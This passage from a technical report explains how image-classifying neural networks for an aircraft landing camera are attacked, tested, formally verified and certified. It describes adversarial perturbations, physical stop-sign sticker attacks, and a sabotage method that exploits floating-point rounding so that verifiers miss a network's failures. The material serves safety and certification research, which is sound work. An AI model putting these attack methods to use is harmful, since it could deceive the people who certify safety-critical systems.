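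Sometimes the gradient is useless to an attack, a problem known as gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks so confident that the computer's limited precision rounded their gradients to zero. This left the attack with no direction to follow, so the networks looked robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed against attacks that used approximate gradients from another model or no gradients at all.

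AutoAttack is designed to avoid such false results by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the nearest point at which the answer changes, and the last alters random squares of the image without using gradients. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended networks, robust accuracy was lower than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

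AutoAttack is now the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The best entries build on adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images as they go and teach the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives these figures for the leaders:

| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
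|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 8/255, about 3% of the range | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255, about 1.6% of the range | 78.80% | 62.12% |

After a decade of research, the best classifier on the leaderboard for sorting small pictures into ten categories still fails on about a quarter of the pictures when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 3%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

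These figures are also upper bounds, because a stronger attack might lower them. The CIFAR-10 leader, a network modified with a method called MeanSparse, scored 78.21% against 50 steps of PGD in *MeanSparse* (2024), almost three points higher than its score against AutoAttack. RobustBench invites researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence and aims to report the lowest figure anyone has found.

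No single attack is best in every case. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared attacks that may alter only a few pixels, but by any amount. Against two networks trained to resist a particular gradient attack, that attack failed on far more images than a random search did. On ImageNet, where the attacks could alter 50 pixels, the random search did worse on three of five networks, by 9.8 points on one. An authority that reads "the attack failed" in an application would need to know which attack the company ran, how long it searched and whether anyone had adapted it to the network.

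### What robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 of the 186 robust networks on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, for the test in the table above, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Every ImageNet comparison used the exact design, so poor matching does not explain the loss there.

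In a safety case, the claim that a network is robust can conflict with the claim that it is accurate. A network that locates runways from a landing camera might well be less safe if it resists small changes to the image but gets the runway's position wrong more often in clear weather.

Some researchers think the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) with one strong clue, which points to the right answer 95% of the time, and many faint ones. A classifier that averages the faint clues can be right more than 99% of the time, but these clues are so weak that an attacker can reverse all of them at once with small changes. They proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this task is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that used only the strong clue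 would be 95% accurate with or without an attack.

This shows that a trade-off can exist, but real images may not have one. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest two images of different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set differed by 0.21 in ℓ∞, almost seven times the permitted change of 8/255. A function could therefore classify every image correctly and give the same answer for all images within the permitted change. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods. Later results give this some support, since the average accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. But a function that is both accurate and robust can exist without anyone being able to find it from a limited set of examples.

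Another reply is that the usual definition of robustness is flawed because it requires the same answer everywhere in the ball, even where the right answer has changed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found evidence of this on CIFAR-10. They showed people the images that had fooled their best network and estimated that humans would get only about 90% of attacked images right. In the other 10% or so, the attack had changed the image so that the original label no longer described it well. They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the networks and training sets became. They predicted that reaching the human level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

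The human study was small, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a few altered pixels can hide a horse's head. A 3% change is much less likely to make a runway in a sharp photograph look like something else. Still, a company that chooses a size limit should check that the correct output stays the same for changes within it.

### Changes that fall outside the ball

For a landing camera, changes that fall outside the ball are the greater worry. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full range moves every pixel value by 0.1, about three times the limit in the CIFAR-10 test and six times the limit for ImageNet. This doesn't change where the runway is in the image, and a pilot would barely notice the difference.

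Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested changes of this kind. They applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. The error rate on clean images was 43.5% for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 23.9% for ResNet-50, from 2015. ResNet-50 also made fewer mistakes on corrupted images, with an error rate averaging 77% of AlexNet's. But the extra errors that corruption caused were 105% of AlexNet's, so ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images because it was more accurate to begin with.

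Training against small pixel changes does not reliably help with other kinds of change. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that adversarial training improved performance on noise and most kinds of blur but made networks worse in fog and at low contrast. A good score in the ℓ∞ test could therefore be a misleading guide to how a network will perform when an aircraft approaches in mist.

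Stickers alter a few pixels by a large amount. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but the overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested. The engineering tolerance of the whole system was larger than the classifier's radius would suggest. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign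 has to prevent detection from the moment it comes into view.

Dirt on a lens is more like a sticker than faint noise, so a limit on the number of affected pixels suits it better than an ℓ∞ limit. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) bounds the error of a position estimate under such a limit. The guarantee holds whether the affected pixels are scattered over the image or clustered in one corner, but not if their number exceeds the limit.

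When the camera tilts, nearly every pixel changes, but a single number describes the whole disturbance. Theau and Ducoffe therefore searched over the roll angle of the camera and the contrast of the image instead of over pixels. They took the ranges from flight conditions:

- up to 5 degrees of roll for ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence
- 10 to 15 degrees for heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres
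- 20 to 30 degrees for extreme conditions

Even with at most two numbers to vary, the gradient attack adapted from AutoAttack often got stuck at the nearest local maximum and found smaller errors than random sampling did. A company that relied on it would have overestimated the system's robustness. A method that divides the range into rectangles and discards those that cannot contain the worst case did better. It ruled out more than 80% of the search space within ten rounds and found settings at which the position error exceeded 1,000 metres. Its guarantee does not cover sideways shifts of the image and holds only under certain conditions, including that the detector keeps choosing the same runway candidate throughout the range.

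Weather is harder to reduce to two numbers. Luo and colleagues argue that pixel norms describe it badly, because they let each pixel vary independently while fog or a change of lighting moves many pixels together. Their alternative starts with one image and several altered versions, such as the same aircraft in rain or with dust on the lens. The permitted changes are all the blends of these images:

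X = α₀X₀ + α₁X₁ + … + αₙXₙ, where no α is negative and they add up to 1

This set exactly captures every level of brightness or contrast between the extremes, and it approximates other changes such as shifts in colour. The changes can be much larger than a pixel norm would allow and still look realistic. But the set contains only the changes the engineers thought to include, so a proof for rain and dust does not cover a low sun.

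Robustness to one type of change often does not carry over to another. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Against whichever attack was most effective, the networks did worse than random guessing, even though their average results were improving. To certify a network, the company therefore has to list the disturbances its camera will meet and test the network against each one. EASA's objectives, which include snow, fog and sensor noise, are already a step in this direction.

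### Does an attacker belong in a safety analysis?

Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" for convenience and note that the mathematics does not require intent. A worst-case change is the same whether a person or a faulty sensor produces it. But its probability is very different in the two cases, and researchers disagree about whether a safety analysis should consider it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accept that attackers exist but doubt that they would limit themselves to invisible changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. The standard limit on the size of a change makes sense only if the attacker can edit the image and must also escape notice by someone comparing it with the original, and they found no convincing real case that required this. They want researchers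 to start with what a particular attacker could do and would gain. Wind can also knock over a sign and cause the same failure, so an ordinary hazard analysis should include fallen signs whether or not an attack is expected.

The paper by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues gives a reason to keep small changes in the safety analysis. It argues that adversarial examples are the nearest of the errors that a network also makes in random noise. Suppose noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every pixel value and the network then errs on a share μ of the noisy images. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, its distance from the original image is

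d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, the nearest mistake is 2.33σ away in ℓ2. The noise itself is far longer, because it adds up over all the pixels. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it has a length of about 388σ. A network that handles 99% of noisy images correctly will therefore have a mistake more than 160 times closer than a typical noisy image. If the boundary is curved, at least half of the noisy images still lie within 2.33σ of an error.

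On this view, adversarial examples are no more surprising than errors on noisy images, and reducing one should reduce the other. The formula also converts a distance into a failure rate, which is needed for the hazard analysis. But it also makes adversarial examples look less alarming, because even if the network erred on only one noisy image in a billion, the nearest mistake would be just 6σ away. An attacker could find that mistake easily, though random noise would almost never hit it.

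A proven radius alone cannot be converted into a failure rate. Suppose a company proves a radius of 0.25 in ℓ2, and the camera's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel value. A typical noisy image is at a distance of about 19 from the original, far outside the proven ball. If the decision boundary were flat, the failure rate would be about 3 in 10 million images, but nobody has shown that it is flat, and the proof does not cover images that far away. The calculation also applies only to random noise, so it does not cover fog.

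The third position is that attackers belong in a separate security assessment. Safety analysts work with failure rates, and an attack does not have one because the attacker chooses the moment and the input. A fault that would occur by chance once in a billion flight hours could occur whenever an attacker wants it to. Tamponi and colleagues add that protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

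The EU's AI Act also separates faults from attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, call this distinction artificial because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act counts both as cyber threats. A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can serve as evidence of compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, so the conflict has practical consequences.

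EASA's concept paper covers attacks under both security and robustness. It asks the applicant to identify security risks under objective IS-01, including "evasion" attacks, which use small input changes to cause large output errors. For verifying protection against these attacks, it refers to the adversarial test cases in its robustness objective, LM-13. EASA also says that no protective measure has proved effective in all cases and that a network's protection may lose effectiveness faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems with learned components to fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

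It seems sensible for the safety and security teams to share tests, since the same altered images can show both how fragile a network is and what an attacker could exploit. But the safety team has to estimate how often similar changes occur by chance, while the security team has to ask who could get access to the camera, its wiring or the runway markings. The draft ED-324 standard excludes information security, and the danger of dividing the work this way is that each team may assume the other has covered adversarial inputs.

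## How a margin is proved

Proving a minimum robustness radius always means showing that no input in a region breaks a given property, which no attack can do. For a landing camera, the region might be all images within an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255 from a test image, and the property might be that no predicted runway corner moves by more than 1.5 pixels.

A verifier is a program that answers such questions. It tries either to prove that no input in the region breaks the property or to find a counterexample, an input that does. The certified radius is the largest radius around an input for which the verifier can prove the property. The true robustness radius may be larger but cannot be smaller.

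### A network small enough to check by hand

A verifier works on the network's formulas, and for a tiny network a person can do the same with pencil and paper. This one has two inputs, two neurons and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2

ReLU, a very common neuron operation, keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The network counts as safe while s is positive. For the input (1.0, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and s is 0.8. Now let each input vary by up to 0.3 in either direction, so that x₁ ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8. To prove the network safe over these ranges, we must show that s cannot fall to zero anywhere in them.

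The quickest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and so does h₁.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.1.
- s is therefore at least 0.9 − 1.1 − 0.2 = −0.4.

A lower bound of −0.4 doesn't show whether the network is safe or unsafe. No input in the region produces that score, because h₁ is 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.7, while h₂ is 1.1 only when x₁ is 1.3. The intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x₁.

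Splitting the problem into two cases recovers it. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, and the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.7. These cases cover the whole region, so s is at least 0.2 everywhere in it and the network is safe there.

The same calculations give a certified radius. If each input may move by up to r, the intervals give a lower bound on s of 0.8 − 4r, which is positive for r below 0.2. The Lipschitz constant of each layer is 2 in ℓ∞, so their product is 4 and the certified radius is again 0.8/4 = 0.2. The two cases give a tighter lower bound of 0.8 − 2r, which is positive for r below 0.4. This is the true radius, because the input (1.0, 0.1) has a score of zero.

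Interval propagation is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, but incomplete, meaning it can't prove some true properties even with unlimited time.

### Bounds made of straight lines

The verifiers that do best today use a better incomplete method called CROWN, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so the bounds still contain x₁ and x₂. Suppose the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The ReLU's graph then lies below the line that joins its two ends:

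ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For h₂ in the small network, l is −0.1 and u is 1.1, so h₂ is at most 0.917(x₁ − x₂) + 0.092. Putting this into the score gives

s ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.292

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.15, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2. This proves that the network is safe without splitting anything.

| Method | Proven minimum score when inputs move by 0.3 | Certified radius |
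|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Straight lines | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Two cases | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The lines are still an approximation, and in a deep network the slack from one layer widens the bounds in the next. α-CROWN adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. If that bound is still below zero, the verifier has to split the problem into smaller cases.

### Searching all the cases

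Only neurons whose input can have either sign need splitting. The small network has one, because x₁ + x₂ is always positive in the region. Each additional such neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Complete verifiers are practical only because they can usually rule out huge groups of cases at once.

In branch and bound, the verifier first computes a quick lower bound on the margin for the whole region and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it splits one neuron or cuts the input region in two, then bounds each part. It discards every part with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest. For the small network, intervals give a lower bound of −0.4 on the whole region. Cutting the range of x₁ in half raises the bound to −0.1 on each half, and halving each of those again raises it to 0.05 on all four quarters, which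 completes the proof.

In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), engineers write the network as a set of linear inequalities plus some variables that must be 0 or 1, and then use a general-purpose solver to find the lowest score. For h₂ the inequalities are

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₂ ≤ 1.1a, h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 0.1(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces h₂ to equal x₁ − x₂, and setting it to 0 forces h₂ to be zero, so the value of a determines which of the two cases applies.

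A third approach uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains why ordinary SMT solvers performed poorly on neural networks. Apart from the ReLUs, a network is a list of linear equations, which the simplex algorithm handles easily. But each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

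*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, avoided much of this by postponing the splits. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes it, the solver temporarily allows a mismatch between a ReLU's input and output and corrects it later. To look for an unsafe input in the small network, it might start with x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0.2, h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.7, which gives a score of zero. But h₂ should be 0.5. Once the solver corrects it, the score rises to 0.2 and the assignment is no longer a counterexample. The solver splits a neuron only if such corrections fail, and *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that the solver can often ignore many of the ReLUs.

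### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The first serious test for Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe the encounter with the other aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for the possible turn advisories. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the advice should satisfy over whole ranges of encounters. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods, but checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

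The same networks are now a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. The verifiers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem. The organisers ran all 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost, and gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one.

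α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and it answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University made in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN also won the previous year.

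One entrant, SuperSimple, ran an attack and then linear bounds, with no splitting, and found 544 proofs. The difference between that and 1,982 gives some idea of how much the search adds, but it is an overestimate because several benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can already verify.

A company should not expect to prove 94% of whatever it wants to know. The people who propose a benchmark choose its questions and time limits, and the winning team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. The sizes of the networks, as Ladner and colleagues list them, are more informative:

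| Network | Weights and other parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

VGG-16 is a full-sized network, though it dates from 2014, and some of its 18 questions allow only one pixel to change. The road-image generators are large but have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region instead of splitting neurons. The vision transformers probably best show the gap to current practice. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. ViT-Base, an ordinary version of the same design, has about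 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) notes that transformers now reach billions of parameters.

### Proving robustness by adding noise

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. Engineers build a new classifier g from the original classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

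Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how robust g must be. Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p_A on noisy copies, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter g's answer, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The other classes together have at most the probability that the top class leaves over, so p_B can be set to 1 − p_A. The formula then shortens to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹ is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

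The proof considers the worst possible f. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so a classifier that was right on 99% of the old cloud can't be wrong on all of the new one. It does worst if all its errors lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. Even then, the top class keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used almost the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest mistake, but they had to assume a flat boundary. Here the flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for any boundary. The guarantee applies only to g, not to f by itself.

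Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability. They accepted a 0.1% chance that the limit, and therefore the certificate, was wrong.

A 0.1% chance of error seems far too high for aviation, but reducing it shrinks the certified radius only slightly. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius is about 1.15 with a 0.1% chance of error and about 1.13 with a chance of one in a billion. Using fewer copies shrinks the radius more. With 1,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, it would fall to about 1.0. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an approximate formula for the loss from using fewer copies and applies it to models that process both images and text.

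Running time is a bigger obstacle. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Getting an answer from g without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. An aircraft that relied on g would have to run the network at least a hundred times for every frame.

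The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, which gets about 76% of ImageNet photographs right without any noise. Certified accuracy in their results is the share of images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
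| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small. A change of size 1.0 can turn one pixel value from black to white, or alter a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255. The panda attack had a size of about 2.7.

Later work improved the figures by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before classifying it. The classifier can then be an ordinary one. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to reach a certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found that the cleaned images still differ from the ones the classifier was trained on. They retrained the classifier on the cleaning errors that most disrupted its predictions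 and reported the best certified results so far on ImageNet.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10 it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Such a large gain calls for caution because the guarantee depends on how well the linear approximation fits, whereas Cohen and colleagues' guarantee requires no assumptions about the network. An authority would want a proven limit on the approximation error.

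### Training networks that are easier to prove

A network can be robust and still defeat a verifier because the bounds on it are too loose. Developers can avoid this by making the bounds part of the training. At each step, they compute the worst score that the intervals allow around a training image and adjust the weights to improve it. Doing only this tends to produce an inaccurate network, so a current method called MTL-IBP mixes two measures of error:

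(1 − α) · (error under an attack) + α · (worst error the intervals allow)

A larger α makes the network easier to prove robust but usually less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for recent networks that developers trained this way and then checked with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images each:

| Images and largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
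| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

A company that insists on proof at 8/255 would have to accept a network that misclassifies 43% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 6% for the top network on RobustBench. This would be a bad trade-off for a landing camera. Proof can also be slow, even for these networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier timed out on 5% of images overall and on 14% for one wider network.

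Progress has been gradual. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) set new records in both columns on every benchmark it used except CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks also remain small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the field's standard seven-layer design on images up to 64 pixels wide.

The other option is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known. The product of the layers' constants is a very loose bound for ordinary networks, but it becomes tight if every layer preserves distances, as a rotation does. Hu and colleagues built such a network, LipNeXt, from distance-preserving matrices and operations that shift parts of the image sideways. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer, and making them bigger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt has between one and two billion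 parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Its certificates require no sampling and have no chance of error, and computing one takes little more computation than running the network once. This seems to be the most promising approach for large networks, though it certifies only ℓ2 changes.

### Between the certified points

The gaps between local proofs begin very close to the test images. If a company proves its network stable within 1/255 of a runway image, and camera noise has a standard deviation of 1/255, then about a third of the pixel values in a second photograph from exactly the same spot will differ by more than 1/255. One such pixel value is enough to put the photograph outside the proven region, so almost every image taken in flight would fall into a gap.

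When a network has few inputs, a verifier can check the entire range of those inputs. One VNN-COMP benchmark has nine control tasks with two to six variables each, such as positions and speeds. The verifier has to show that a safety condition holds in every state within the stated limits, not just at test points. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The ACAS Xu properties likewise cover whole ranges of encounters. That system also has a table that corrects the network's remaining errors.

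A camera image gives a network far too many inputs for this, but engineers can sometimes describe a scene with a few numbers. In another benchmark, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The benchmark's designers joined the steering network to a second network that generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs, so a verifier can check it over whole ranges of positions and headings. However, the proof covers only images that the second network can generate. If that network cannot generate a wet taxiway, the steering network might fail on one despite the proof.

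Some researchers prefer to measure robustness over the whole input space. No classifier that gives two different answers can be robust everywhere, because there is a boundary between those answers, and inputs on either side can be arbitrarily close. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates the probability that, for two random inputs no more than ε apart, the network's scores for a given class differ by less than δ. It does this separately for each class because some classes are much more robust than others. The result describes the network's robustness more fully than a thousand local proofs would, but it is a statistical estimate. It also isn't the probability of a failure in flight, because the inputs are drawn from the whole space, and most of them look nothing like a runway.

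A known Lipschitz constant gives a proof that holds for the whole input space, because it limits how much the scores of any two inputs can differ for a given distance between them. With it, the system can compute a certified radius for each new image during the flight, instead of relying on test images that may be nothing like it. The system can hand over to its fallback if the radius is too small, but a large radius does not show that the answer is right.

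Every proof also needs a written property. Stability is easy to write down because it only compares the network's outputs with each other. Collins Aerospace wrote more ambitious properties for networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some require the estimate to change in the right direction when the sensor readings change, and others require it to stay within an expected range for certain readings. Nobody knows how to write a comparable property for recognizing a runway.

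Even a reasonable property may leave out something important. In a VNN-COMP benchmark for object detection, the network passes if at least one of its boxes still shows the right object after the image changes. The proof would still be valid if the network also reported several objects that do not exist.

### Whether the proof fits the computer on board

Verifiers treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers round after almost every step. The network's output can therefore depend on how many digits the computer keeps and the order in which it adds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, because the 32-bit calculation rounds away the 1 before subtracting.

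Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added neurons containing sums of this kind to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that its answers would change in some computing environments. One version was right on 98.11% of the test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked normally with batches of ten. Szász and colleagues tried eight well-known verifiers, including a forerunner of α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the problem in the network sensitive to precision and in the hardest of those sensitive to the order of addition. Jia and Rinard had published a related attack in 2021, but it worked only if the verifier and the deployed network used different precision.

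These networks were sabotaged, and a company is unlikely to sabotage its own. Ordinary rounding errors are small and matter mainly when the proven minimum score is close to zero. But even without sabotage, the competition's organisers have run into them. Until 2026, they accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. They now require inputs to stay exactly within the limits, but concede that results in borderline cases can still depend on the computer.

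Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier is possible if the deployed computer always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier matches that order and precision exactly. This should be easier on an aircraft than on most devices, since its processor and software stay the same after approval. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, is another solution because its rounding error has a known limit. Either way, the company has to verify the converted network that will run on the aircraft, which is consistent with EASA's demand to repeat tests after conversion.

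Verifiers can also contain programming mistakes. In 2026, the scorers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. An authority could more easily trust a verifier that produced proofs a separate, much simpler program could check. Such proofs can be very long, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) shortened them by 37% to 82% by removing unnecessary facts, while adding at most 20% to the verifier's running time. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Even a checked proof might cover only the exact formula, so the company would also have to account for rounding.

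## What counts as an out-of-distribution input

The third claim in the safety case is that the system detects unfamiliar inputs and handles them. Testing this claim requires first deciding which inputs count as unfamiliar. For camera images, no existing definition gives a boundary that an engineer could look up.

### What "outside the distribution" means

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the problem formally. During training, the learner sees only inputs from the training distribution, D_in. In service, inputs come from a mixture:

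D = (1 − π) · D_in + π · D_out

D_out is some other distribution, and π is its share of the inputs. The learner knows neither. An input is OOD if it came from D_out.

This definition depends on which distribution an input came from, but if both distributions can produce the same image, nobody can tell from the image which one did. Detectors therefore need a substitute, such as the support of D_in, which is roughly the set of inputs it can produce, or its density p(x), which is high where training inputs would cluster. A detector can reject every input whose density is below a limit λ, chosen so that, for example, 95% of familiar inputs pass.

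Nobody has specified the support or density of the distribution of runway images. Engineers have only a sample, and Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training images are unambiguously in distribution. Even ordinary test images are almost never blends of training images, so a network has to extrapolate to handle them.

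Even if we knew the density of a distribution, we would still have to choose which inputs count as out-of-distribution. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) note in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution's probability. For a bell curve, one such region leaves out the two tails, and another leaves out a narrow slice around the peak. The second would reject the most common values, which seems absurd, but it contains as much probability as the first.

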